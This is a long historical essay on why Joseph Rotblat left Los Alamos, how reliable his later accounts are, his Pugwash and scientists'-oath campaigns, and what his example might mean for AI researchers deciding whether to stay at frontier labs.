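# Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos and the question of leaving frontier AI labs

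## How Rotblat came to leave Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory in New Mexico. He left before the bomb was finished and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, nearly seven months before the first test. Half a century later he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, meetings he had helped to found for scientists from both sides of the Cold War. AI researchers discuss him because some of them believe that what they are building could end in catastrophe, and they have to decide whether to stay at a frontier AI lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The question is most pressing for people in capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful rather than safer.

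Most people who tell Rotblat's story say simply that he joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, learned that Hitler had no bomb, and quit. Rotblat gave roughly the same account, but he first published it in 1985, forty years later, and researchers who have since gone through his papers think he left a good deal out.

### Why he joined

Early in 1939, in Warsaw, Rotblat ran experiments on uranium fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, which chemists in Berlin had just discovered. He found that the splitting nucleus releases neutrons, each of which could split another nucleus. He calculated that the chain reaction would take less than a microsecond, causing an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he dated the idea of a bomb to February 1939 and said that he tried to push it out of his mind because he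 believed a pure scientist should not work on weapons. He kept returning to it because German scientists had done much of the work that led to fission and might not share his scruples.

In April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He went back to Warsaw in August to fetch his wife, Tola, and showed his calculations to Ludwik Wertenstein, the physicist who had trained him. Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons* reprints Rotblat's later account of the visit. Wertenstein could find no scientific error but refused to advise him on the moral question. He said that he would never do such work himself, but that Rotblat would have to consult his own conscience. Tola was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel, so Rotblat returned alone. He took the last train the Germans let through Berlin before they invaded,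 according to his biographer Andrew Brown in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025). Tola's last letter to him dates from December 1939.

Poland fell within weeks, and Rotblat decided to work on the bomb. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. The Allies therefore needed their own as a deterrent, so that neither side would use one. In 1998 he said this argument had let him still his conscience. He took a plan to Chadwick and began experiments at the end of 1939, at first unaware that anyone else in Britain was working on the problem. The Liverpool work showed that a bomb was feasible but would take a vast industrial effort, which is why the British eventually joined the Americans.

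Rotblat's citizenship complicated his joining the British team, as he told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 in a conversation available as the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. In 1943 a policeman came to his lodgings to process an application for British citizenship that he had never made. Chadwick explained that the agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill admitted only British subjects to the American project. The other foreigners on the team, including Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, became British almost overnight. Rotblat refused because he meant to go home after the war. Chadwick left without him, raised the matter with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), and about two weeks later cabled Rotblat to come. Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944 as the only member of the British team who was not a British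 subject.

### What he wrote in 1985

*Leaving the Bomb Project* appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 1985, and the Nuclear Museum reprints its pages on Los Alamos as *Rotblat Account*. These pages begin in March 1944, when Rotblat was living with the Chadwicks and Groves often dined there on his visits to the laboratory. One evening Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to "subdue the Soviets". Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened Poland to invasion. But he felt the remark was a betrayal of an ally, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to tie down the German army and he had believed that he was working to prevent a Nazi victory.

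Rotblat then began talking with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on a special radio. Sometimes Bohr stayed and talked about the nuclear arms race between East and West that he expected after the war. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had never thought in those terms before, and that his sense of a scientist's personal responsibility grew out of these conversations.

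Meanwhile, the original reason for the work was weakening. Rotblat sat on the laboratory's coordinating council, where he heard how much the physicists were still struggling with implosion, the technique of crushing the bomb's core with shaped explosives. If the Americans, with all their resources, were taking this long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first, and the war in Europe looked likely to end before anyone had one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. At that point, Rotblat wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to go home.

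When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, showed him a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy. According to the dossier, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly from there to Soviet-held Poland, and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been visiting someone in Santa Fe, a young woman in distress whom he was trying to help, as he told Sherwin. He had Chadwick's permission, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents had supplied dates and conversations, and Rotblat could show that these were invented. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless. In 1950 the FBI traced the woman to California, and she flatly denied the story, which gives this part of the account some outside support.

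De Silva still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody at Los Alamos why he was leaving. A 2005 memorial article in The New York Review of Books, whose author had exchanged emails with Rotblat up to the week of his death, adds that security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he talked. Rotblat and Chadwick therefore agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party.

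When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he packed his research notes and correspondence into a box his assistant had made. He stopped for a few days with the Chadwicks in Washington, and Chadwick helped him load the box onto the train to New York. When Rotblat arrived a few hours later, the box was gone, and nobody ever found it.

Rotblat kept quiet about most of this for forty years. He told Sherwin that he did not want to talk about it, and he wrote the article only because the *Bulletin* asked him to. John Holdren, who sat on its board, made writing it a condition of a favour Rotblat wanted from him.

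### Why the others stayed

Many physicists at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat but did not leave when he did. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. These physicists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others accepted that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and left their moral concerns for peacetime. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

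This is one man's impression. Rotblat could not discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone once he had asked to go, so he based the list on earlier conversations and on others held long afterwards. It also omits the important fact that he knew more than his colleagues did. Chadwick had moved to Washington in mid-1944 and saw high-level intelligence, some of which he passed on to Rotblat. Groves tried to keep the news about Germany from the scientists so that they would go on working. In December 1944, many people at Los Alamos may have stayed because, as far as they knew, the race with Germany was still on. They no longer had that excuse after Germany surrendered in May 1945, so Rotblat's explanations have to account for why people stayed after that.

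Sherwin asked Rotblat what had made him different. Rotblat replied that people in any large group will react to the same events across a spectrum, and somebody has to be at the end of it. He also felt a particular responsibility because he had started the work in Liverpool on his own initiative, whereas most of his colleagues had been recruited by others. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if the same situation arose again.

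### Did he jump, or did Chadwick push him?

Brown's biography of Rotblat, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience*, came out in 2012. According to a British Pugwash conference notice, *Rotblat* (2011), Brown had already spoken about discoveries in Rotblat's archive that bore on the departure. The bluntest version of his argument is second-hand: in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2012) reported a talk in which Brown argued that Rotblat did not simply leave but "was actually pushed out".

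The argument begins with some French scientists whom Groves had let join the project at Britain's insistence, though he confined them to Canada and kept American data from them. Once the Allies had freed France, these men wanted to go back and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. This alarmed Groves and led to a diplomatic row between Washington and London. Chadwick had to keep Groves's goodwill, so it suited him to remove everyone who was not British from the British mission. If Rotblat was right about the naturalisations, he was the only non-British member of the mission at Los Alamos.

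According to Brown, Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. He thought Rotblat had wider experience of the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, than anyone then in England, and Rotblat knew a great deal about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. Chadwick wanted him to revive the department and collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing back from America.

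Wellerstein had not yet read Brown's book when he wrote his post. Edwin Lyman, who reviewed it for *New Scientist* in *Rotblat's pursuit of nuclear peace* (2012), concluded that moral qualms were clearly a major motive within a more complex story. Brown's 2025 article is milder than his talk as Wellerstein reported it. In the article, Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's "moralistic account", but "no less noble", and does not mention the French.

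A good deal turns on the order of events in 1944:

- **25 February.** Groves's appointment book has Rotblat in his Washington office at 8:30 in the morning. Robert S. (Stan) Norris, Groves's biographer, supplied this entry in a comment under Wellerstein's post.
- **25–29 March.** Groves visits Los Alamos. Norris thinks this the likeliest time for the dinner.
- **October.** Chadwick tells Rotblat that Germany is not working on a bomb, by Rotblat's recollection in 1989.
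- **Late November or early December.** The Alsos mission, the American intelligence operation that found out how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb, convinces Groves that there is no serious German programme. Its best evidence came from Strasbourg.
- **December.** The French dispute surfaces.
- **24 December.** Rotblat sails.

If the October date is right, Rotblat had made up his mind before the French row began, so the row could not have prompted his request, though it may have made Chadwick and Groves readier to grant it. If he heard the news only after Strasbourg, his request and the row fall within the same few weeks, and Brown's version is much harder to rule out. Sherwin doubted the October date because, as far as he knew, nobody had solid information about the German failure before the Alsos mission. Rotblat stood by it and said that intelligence had reached Chadwick before Alsos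 produced direct evidence. Yet the memorial article in The New York Review of Books connects the news that persuaded him to leave with the Alsos findings at Strasbourg. His memory for dates was also imperfect. He told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, which the entry in Groves's appointment book makes very unlikely.

The two versions also differ about Chadwick. Rotblat remembered that Chadwick was unhappy with the request and warned it would cause a lot of unpleasantness with the Americans. According to the Digital Commonwealth catalogue entry for another late interview, the US authorities nearly blocked his departure. Both details fit poorly with the version in which he was pushed out. Perhaps Chadwick objected in the autumn and saw the advantages of Rotblat's leaving by December, but this is a guess.

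Much of the rest is consistent. Rotblat could have lost his reason for being there and asked to go, and Chadwick could have found his departure convenient. Rotblat told Sherwin that the cover story was partly true, since he had heard nothing of Tola for years and wanted to find her. (She died in the Holocaust, as he learned in 1945.) Brown pointed out in his talk that Rotblat had acknowledged leaving personal elements out of his story and had added that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". Rotblat's account does contradict the strong reading of "pushed out", on which Chadwick made the decision and the German news was an afterthought, but nothing in Brown's 2025 article requires that reading.

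### The box and the dinner

The story of the lost box is less well supported. Martin Underwood, a physicist who worked on Rotblat's papers, argued in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) that the papers are inconsistent with parts of what Rotblat wrote. The Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds many of Rotblat's personal papers from Los Alamos, and Underwood called their presence there "totally at odds" with the story of the train. Rotblat wrote that he had packed "all my documents" in the box, which counts against the possibility that some papers travelled separately. Either he exaggerated the loss or he misremembered it. His motive for leaving does not depend on the box, but the reliability of his forty-year-old memory matters for everything else that only he witnessed.

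Rotblat's later accounts are the main evidence for Groves's remark at the dinner. Chadwick said nothing in reply to Groves, and Rotblat told nobody at the time, with the possible exception of his colleague Martin Deutsch. Rotblat's wording also changed, from the real purpose of the bomb in 1985 to one purpose among others in 1989. The historian Barton Bernstein questioned whether Rotblat remembered the remark accurately. Wellerstein finds it plausible but a little "too perfect". Brown suggested that Groves might have said it to test Rotblat's loyalty. Bernstein thought this reading was responsible but was not ready to adopt it.

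Groves's own testimony, though, is the best evidence for the substance of Rotblat's account. At the 1954 hearing on the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, Groves testified that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project in September 1942 he had come to regard Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the project accordingly. A man who held that view could easily have voiced it over dinner eighteen months later. The testimony doesn't prove that he did, and it could conceivably have influenced Rotblat's memory, since Rotblat wrote his article long after it became public. Rotblat hedged by writing "Whatever his exact words, his real meaning was clear", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

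Norris asked why Rotblat stayed for another eight months if the remark was such a shock. Another reader answered with passages from Rotblat's later interviews. In the one for the National Security Archive, Rotblat said that he had doubted the German threat almost from his arrival, but kept working, unhappily, because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. He left when that uncertainty ended. In his emails of 2005 he said more explicitly that the remark had shocked him, but that he left because of the news about Germany. Norris replied that this did seem the stronger explanation. The delay is therefore hard to explain only if the dinner was the turning point. Rotblat did not say it was, although he made that mistake easy by opening his story with the dinner. The delay does show that he was prepared to go on building a bomb for most of a year after hearing what Groves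 wanted it for, so long as there was some chance of a German one.

### The only scientist to leave?

Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. *Joseph Rotblat*, in Physics Today, says "perhaps the only scientist". The qualified version is better because Rotblat's official reason for going home was worry about his wife. If anyone else left Los Alamos or another project site for reasons of conscience and got the same instructions from security, the files would also show a personal reason such as family troubles, so personnel records could hardly settle whether Rotblat was the only one.

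Rotblat left "on moral grounds" because he thought his one justification for building this bomb had gone, not because he had come to think that building a bomb was always wrong. According to Brown, as Wellerstein reports, he went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join the British bomb programme.

A few physicists refused to have anything to do with the wartime bomb project. Patrick Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and Lise Meitner, who had worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch what happens when a uranium nucleus splits. Franco Rasetti, an Italian who had worked on neutrons with Enrico Fermi in Rome and spent the war in Quebec, also refused. Wertenstein had told Rotblat in August 1939 that he would never do this kind of work, but at that point there was no project for him to turn down.

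## What he did after leaving, and his oath for scientists

Back in Liverpool, Rotblat first returned to nuclear physics and ran the university's depleted department while Chadwick was still in America. According to Brown, he resolved after Hiroshima to campaign against nuclear weapons and to give up academic nuclear physics for medical physics, where his work could help people directly.

After leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat called for a three-year moratorium on atomic research while still teaching future recruits to the British bomb programme. He also agreed with Chadwick to build a large new accelerator in Liverpool, and chose the crypt of an unbuilt cathedral as the site because the shape of the land would block some of the radiation. He did not move to the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London until 1950. Chadwick, trying to keep him, warned that he was close to election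 to the Royal Society and would never get in if he took the job. The Society did elect him, when he was 86.

Rotblat first campaigned through the Atomic Scientists' Association, which he helped to set up in 1946. In 1947–48 it ran the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the dangers of nuclear weapons and the hoped-for benefits of nuclear power. The historian Lawrence Wittner, drawing on formerly secret British records, wrote for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that the prime minister, Clement Attlee, objected to government cooperation with the train. Attlee also turned down Rotblat's invitation to visit it, on the advice of his foreign and defence ministers. The association had little influence. Rotblat recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that once Britain had decided to make its own bomb, vice-presidents close to the government blocked almost any antinuclear statement.

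### The Bravo fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of its 23 crew later died.

The BBC asked Rotblat to explain the hydrogen bomb on television that April. He gave the official account, in which a fission bomb supplies the heat that makes hydrogen nuclei fuse. Most of the radioactivity in fallout comes from the fragments of split nuclei, so if fission served only as the trigger, the new bomb would have a thousand times the blast and heat of the Hiroshima bomb but hardly any more radioactivity. Rotblat in effect told viewers that it was a "clean" bomb.

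In August he met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist who had measured the radioactivity on the boat and who gave him a memo of the data. The figures did not fit a clean bomb. By Brown's account, about 60 per cent of the dust consisted of rare-earth isotopes, which are typical fission products. Another clue, mentioned in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons*, was uranium-237, which forms when a very fast neutron knocks a neutron out of uranium-238, the common kind of uranium.

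By October Rotblat had worked out that the bomb must have a third stage. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but the fast neutrons from fusion can split it. The designers had evidently added layers of it, so that fission set off fusion and fusion set off much more fission. The radioactivity therefore increased by nearly the same factor as the blast.

Rotblat felt bad about having misinformed the public. When the US Atomic Energy Commission implied that the fallout was no danger to health, he published his analysis, which used no inside knowledge, although the British government tried to stop him. The Cabinet had just decided in secret to build hydrogen bombs, and it worried that the Americans would suspect another leak from a Manhattan Project veteran.

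*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the public alarm over nuclear testing to the accident itself, which newspapers around the world had covered, and to several scientists who disputed the official reassurances. Rotblat's particular contribution was to explain why the fallout was so bad. In *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998), he overstated the paper's effect when he wrote that it caused a sensation and that nuclear testing then became a matter of public concern.

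### The manifesto and the Pugwash Conferences

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had appeared on the same BBC programme, and Rotblat kept him informed about the analysis. In December 1954 Russell gave a radio talk on the danger of thermonuclear war, then drafted a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955, and Russell read it to the press in London on 9 July. The eleven signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that human survival was in doubt, urged mankind to renounce war, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Rotblat, at 46, was the youngest signatory. He chaired the press conference because he was the only one who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions.

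The meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a house. Eaton paid the costs. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Rotblat had thought they would probably break up in disagreement, but they agreed to keep meeting. He became the group's secretary-general and did most of the organising.

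That December a small committee argued over what the meetings should be for. Russell wanted large gatherings that would issue resolutions to the world, while the physicist Leo Szilard wanted small ones aimed at governments. The committee settled on private meetings, with larger annual conferences alongside them. A typical workshop had 25 to 30 participants, no journalists, and no obligation to agree on anything. Participants represented only themselves, so they could try out half-formed ideas that an official negotiator could not have raised without seeming to commit a government.

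Rotblat worked hard to keep Pugwash respectable to both sides. He resigned from the executive of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament after about a month, partly because he and Russell thought the two organisations might diverge. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, proposed that Pugwash send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this as propaganda and prevailed, and Topchiev privately thanked him.

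The rule that participants attended as individuals was only partly followed. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Chinese government controlled its delegation and that some American participants kept in close touch with the White House. At the first conference, the Soviet group's interpreter added party propaganda to Topchiev's speech, until a native Russian speaker on the American side gave the correct translation.

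British officials at first thought the conferences little better than "Communist front gatherings", according to the records Wittner read. In 1958 they arranged for a firm supporter of government policy to attend. Two years later the Foreign Office hoped that the Royal Society would take over British participation and that Rotblat's committee would close. Rotblat would not take direction, and in 1963 an official complained that it was difficult to get him "to pay any attention to what we think". But by then the government had decided that Pugwash was useful for educating Soviet experts and picking up ideas. It gave Rotblat a CBE, a state honour, in 1964.

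### How much credit Pugwash deserves

Rotblat said Pugwash had contributed to many treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that other organisations had worked on them too and that it was hard to say how much credit any one group deserved.

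There is fairly good evidence that Pugwash helped bring about the test ban. Solly Zuckerman, a senior British scientific adviser, said that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". He said this almost thirty years after the negotiations, but he had been directly involved in them, and Wittner also credits Pugwash with a key part.

There is archival evidence from Moscow for Pugwash's role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American scientists tried to persuade their Soviet counterparts that missile defences were dangerous because they would weaken each side's ability to retaliate, and the treaty restricted such defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied this in Soviet archives, found one 1972 report particularly valuable. However, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had a strong incentive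 to exaggerate the results. Evangelista also makes a case for Pugwash's role in the 1987 treaty.

The rest of the list is harder to check because many of the records are still secret and participants, above all Rotblat, wrote much of the history. Kraft and colleagues seem about right to conclude that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may have influenced policy directly.

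The American argument about missile defence assumed that both sides would keep enough nuclear weapons to deter each other, whereas Rotblat wanted to abolish them all. He defended arms control treaties as a way to slow the arms race until abolition became possible.

### What he thought scientists owed

In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), Rotblat said that governments had decided to use the bomb and build up the arsenals, but that scientists on both sides had kept the arms race going by proposing new weapons. He asked whether any scientist should work on weapons of mass destruction, and answered by reading a statement from Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and now called on scientists in all countries to stop such work. Rotblat said that if everyone did so, the arms race would be over. His claim depends on everyone refusing together, so it does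 not show that one person's refusal would slow the arms race.

He gave his reasons at more length in *The social conscience of scientists* (1999). Scientists could once say that they only discovered things and that other people applied them, often decades later. By the late twentieth century, the same people might do both within a short time. Scientists also understood the technical problems better than politicians or the public did, and he thought this knowledge brought responsibility.

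Rotblat thought scientists had a duty to do more than refuse the work. In his Nobel lecture, he said that whistleblowing should become part of their ethos, whatever the reprisals. His example was Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician who revealed that the Dimona plant where he had worked was producing plutonium for weapons. Israel sentenced Vanunu to 18 years in prison, and he spent most of that time in solitary confinement. Rotblat, who had kept quiet about his own departure until 1985, thought the punishment was disproportionate and said that Vanunu had suffered enough.

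In *Science and Human Values* (2003), Rotblat wrote that a scientist who discovers that an employer is secretly developing something harmful should tell the relevant authorities or, if necessary, the public. Since people who do this can lose their jobs or their freedom, he wanted legislation to give them immunity.

### The oath

Underwood traces Rotblat's belief in an oath for scientists to Wertenstein, who taught him that scientists are always responsible for the consequences of their work. Rotblat raised the idea in his Nobel lecture, and in 1999 he argued for it at the World Conference on Science in Hungary and in the journal *Science*. He backed wording from the American student branch of Pugwash, in which graduates promise not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment" and to consider the ethics of their work before they act. By 2003, he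 wrote, thousands of young scientists had taken this pledge.

Rotblat wanted universities to introduce the pledge at science degree ceremonies, after students had taken courses on ethics. It would therefore reach new graduates but not working scientists. For senior scientists, he proposed that national academies write ethics into their charters and set up committees to review research projects for long-term harm, starting with genetic engineering.

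Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reports that Rotblat conceded the pledge would hardly be binding. He thought it would have symbolic value and would make young scientists think before they chose a line of research. In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century* (1999), he also argued that scientists would do better to restrain themselves first, since governments can cut off money or impose restrictive rules. But a pledge that nobody enforces gives a government little reason to hold back. The review committees are the stronger part of his proposal, because they would examine a project whether or not the people running it had scruples.

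The biologist Lewis Wolpert criticised the pledge in an essay for the Nobel Prize website in 2002. His main objection was that nobody can predict what research will discover or how others will use it. For example, in the 1960s biologists moved nuclei from the cells of developing and adult frogs into eggs, to find out whether genes are lost or permanently switched off as an embryo grows. Some of the eggs developed into cloned frogs, which was incidental to the experiment. Wolpert concluded that scientists should make their work and its possible applications public, and leave decisions about its use to elected representatives.

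Rotblat answered that the gap between discovery and use had largely closed. That is too sweeping, since the frog experiments are a fair counterexample, but uncertainty about some research does not excuse people who can see where their own is leading. Rotblat had thought of an atomic bomb within weeks of learning about fission. He also quoted with approval a European Physical Society oath in which members promise that if they later come to believe others are using their work to harm humanity, they will "endeavour to stop these developments".

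The vagueness of the student pledge is a more serious problem. Wolpert thought it would rule out any work for the army or the defence industry. Rotblat said it was incompatible with careers in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is a much narrower ban. The word "intended" also weakens the pledge, because someone who designs a warhead as a deterrent can honestly deny intending to harm anyone. Rotblat's own aim in 1939 was deterrence, so he could have taken the pledge in good conscience and still worked on the bomb.

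Wolpert also asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for refusing to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. Rotblat had started work on the bomb because he feared Germany might build one, yet the call he endorsed in 1995 makes no exception for such a case. Perhaps he thought an exception was no longer needed, since he said in the same lecture that any rationale for nuclear weapons had disappeared with the Soviet Union.

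AI researchers have had pledges of their own since at least 2018. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a pledge not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders were among the signers. A few months earlier, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had adapted the doctors' oath for people who build AI. Both are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

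## The case for AI researchers leaving as he did

Rotblat meant his pledge for graduates who had not yet started work. Most people who bring up his story when discussing AI are talking about researchers who already work in the field, and they draw different lessons from it.

The mathematician Y Cooper, who studies how deep learning works, takes Rotblat as a role model. In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, written in late 2024, Cooper describes worrying about the social effects of this work and asking Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, for advice. Dijkgraaf suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life, but after reading three biographies Cooper was sure only of not wanting a life like his. Rotblat seemed a better guide because he had kept using his talent without losing sight of his values. Cooper also quotes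 Rotblat's remark that weapons work "becomes an addiction", in which people build the gadget first and find a justification afterwards, and finds it an eerily accurate description of AI research today.

Cooper's modern examples are two resignations over copyright. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the music generation team at Stability AI, left in 2023 because the company insisted on training models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns. Like Rotblat, both gave up good jobs over what their employers were doing. But they objected to how the companies got their data, and a licensing deal could have met that objection. Rotblat no longer had a reason to build a bomb at all, and changing how Los Alamos built it would not have given him one.

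Michael Nielsen's *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), written for an audience full of AI workers, describes four moral paths that people took on the bomb project, including Rotblat's. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks they cared deeply, risked their lives and made a terrible mistake. Robert Wilson joined because, after careful thought, he feared Germany. He half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, but he stayed and regretted it. Oppenheimer was driven by both fear of the Nazis and ambition, and his later explanations sound to Nielsen like self-justification. Rotblat left even though he did not expect his departure to affect the project.

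Nielsen uses Rotblat to answer people who say they may as well take part because their refusal would change nothing. Rotblat's private decision led years later to Pugwash, which nobody could have predicted in 1944. Nielsen is right that a refusal can have unforeseen effects, but these can also be bad, as his own example of Fuchs shows. Nielsen told the audience that he was not yet confident about which choices to recommend.

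Others cite Rotblat to oppose the AI race itself. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* responds to the US Department of Energy's call for one. It quotes Rotblat's complaint that scientists conceived the nuclear age in secrecy and that one state took it over for political dominance. "We, scientists, have a great deal to answer for," he wrote. The article concludes that countries should stop racing, but it doesn't call for anyone to resign. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) puts more weight on individuals. It argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence, and so a moral and political responsibility.

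### The argument step by step

Rotblat's own account of leaving contains an argument that an AI researcher could borrow:

1. I joined this project for reason R.
2. R no longer holds.
3. Without R, the work is too dangerous to justify.
4. So I should stop.

Rotblat's reason for joining was that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. The argument for leaving once that reason is gone also has an unstated premise, that no other good reason has replaced it. Some of his colleagues would have denied this, because they had come to think the bomb would end the war with Japan. Rotblat's remark about finding justifications afterwards suggests asking whether one would have joined for the new reason alone. A physicist who would have signed up in 1943 to build a bomb for use on Japan could honestly stay.

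The first premise assumes that people joined for a reason that events could overturn. Nielsen met a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, they said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". No discovery about a rival would give this person a reason to leave. The argument is stronger for people who joined to influence a company or to beat a worse one.

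Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, follows the same steps without citing Rotblat. In 2016 she thought that people worried about AI should, on balance, try to get jobs at OpenAI, because it was small and they might shape its culture. Then ChatGPT made the product extremely valuable and the race obvious. Elmore now thinks that one more employee cannot influence a company of a thousand people with duties to its investors, and that the company will influence the employee instead. She tells lab staff to quit. Several people who replied to her disputed her second premise because they thought insiders could still do some good.

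The third premise was easier for Rotblat. An atomic bomb is a weapon, whereas AI has many uses, so a researcher who stops believing in the race may still want to work on AI to speed up medicine. How much this matters depends on the risk. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Anyone who accepts even the lower number needs a very good reason to push capabilities forward.

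This kind of danger can arise without a hostile rival. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with the Castle Bravo test, which yielded 15 megatons when its designers, the people who understood the bomb best, had expected 6.

If the danger is great enough, a race may never have been a good reason to join. In 1942 some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled thinking that if the risk was real, it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to chance the end of mankind. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that advises against working at any frontier AI lab, argues similarly that because no lab knows how to make superintelligence safe, capabilities research brings extinction closer whichever company wins. Someone who believes this need not wait for R to lapse. They should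 refuse from the start, as Meitner did, rather than join and leave later like Rotblat.

Even if all the premises hold, stopping the work does not have to mean resigning. Cooper also praises Meredith Whittaker, who spoke up at a Google staff meeting in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to help drones with targeting and surveillance. Workers eventually pressured Google into dropping it. In the discussion under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post asking lab staff to quit, someone suggested a strike to make the labs drop capabilities research in favour of safety. A sceptic replied that for now the strikers would get fired.

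A researcher could instead move to safety research at the same company. The post advising engineers against lab jobs rejects this too, arguing that most safety work there enables or excuses building more powerful models. Its best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it was a breakthrough for selling chatbots. This example shows that a researcher who changes teams may still be doing capabilities research, though it does not show that most safety work has this effect.

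### When the reason is a race

Many people at the labs would say they work there because a less careful rival would otherwise build advanced AI first. Rotblat's similar reason concerned only Germany, which gave up its bomb project without being influenced by the Allied one, which was secret. AI companies watch one another, and each new model gives competitors another reason to hurry. Researchers at every lab can therefore truthfully say that the others are racing, but their own work helps keep the race going. If one rival gives up, several remain, so a researcher who waits for the equivalent of the news from Germany could wait forever.

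But the race reason requires that a rival be close behind and less careful, that the winner use its lead to make AI safer, and that there be no workable way for everyone to slow down together. If any of these conditions fails, R no longer holds, even though the race continues.

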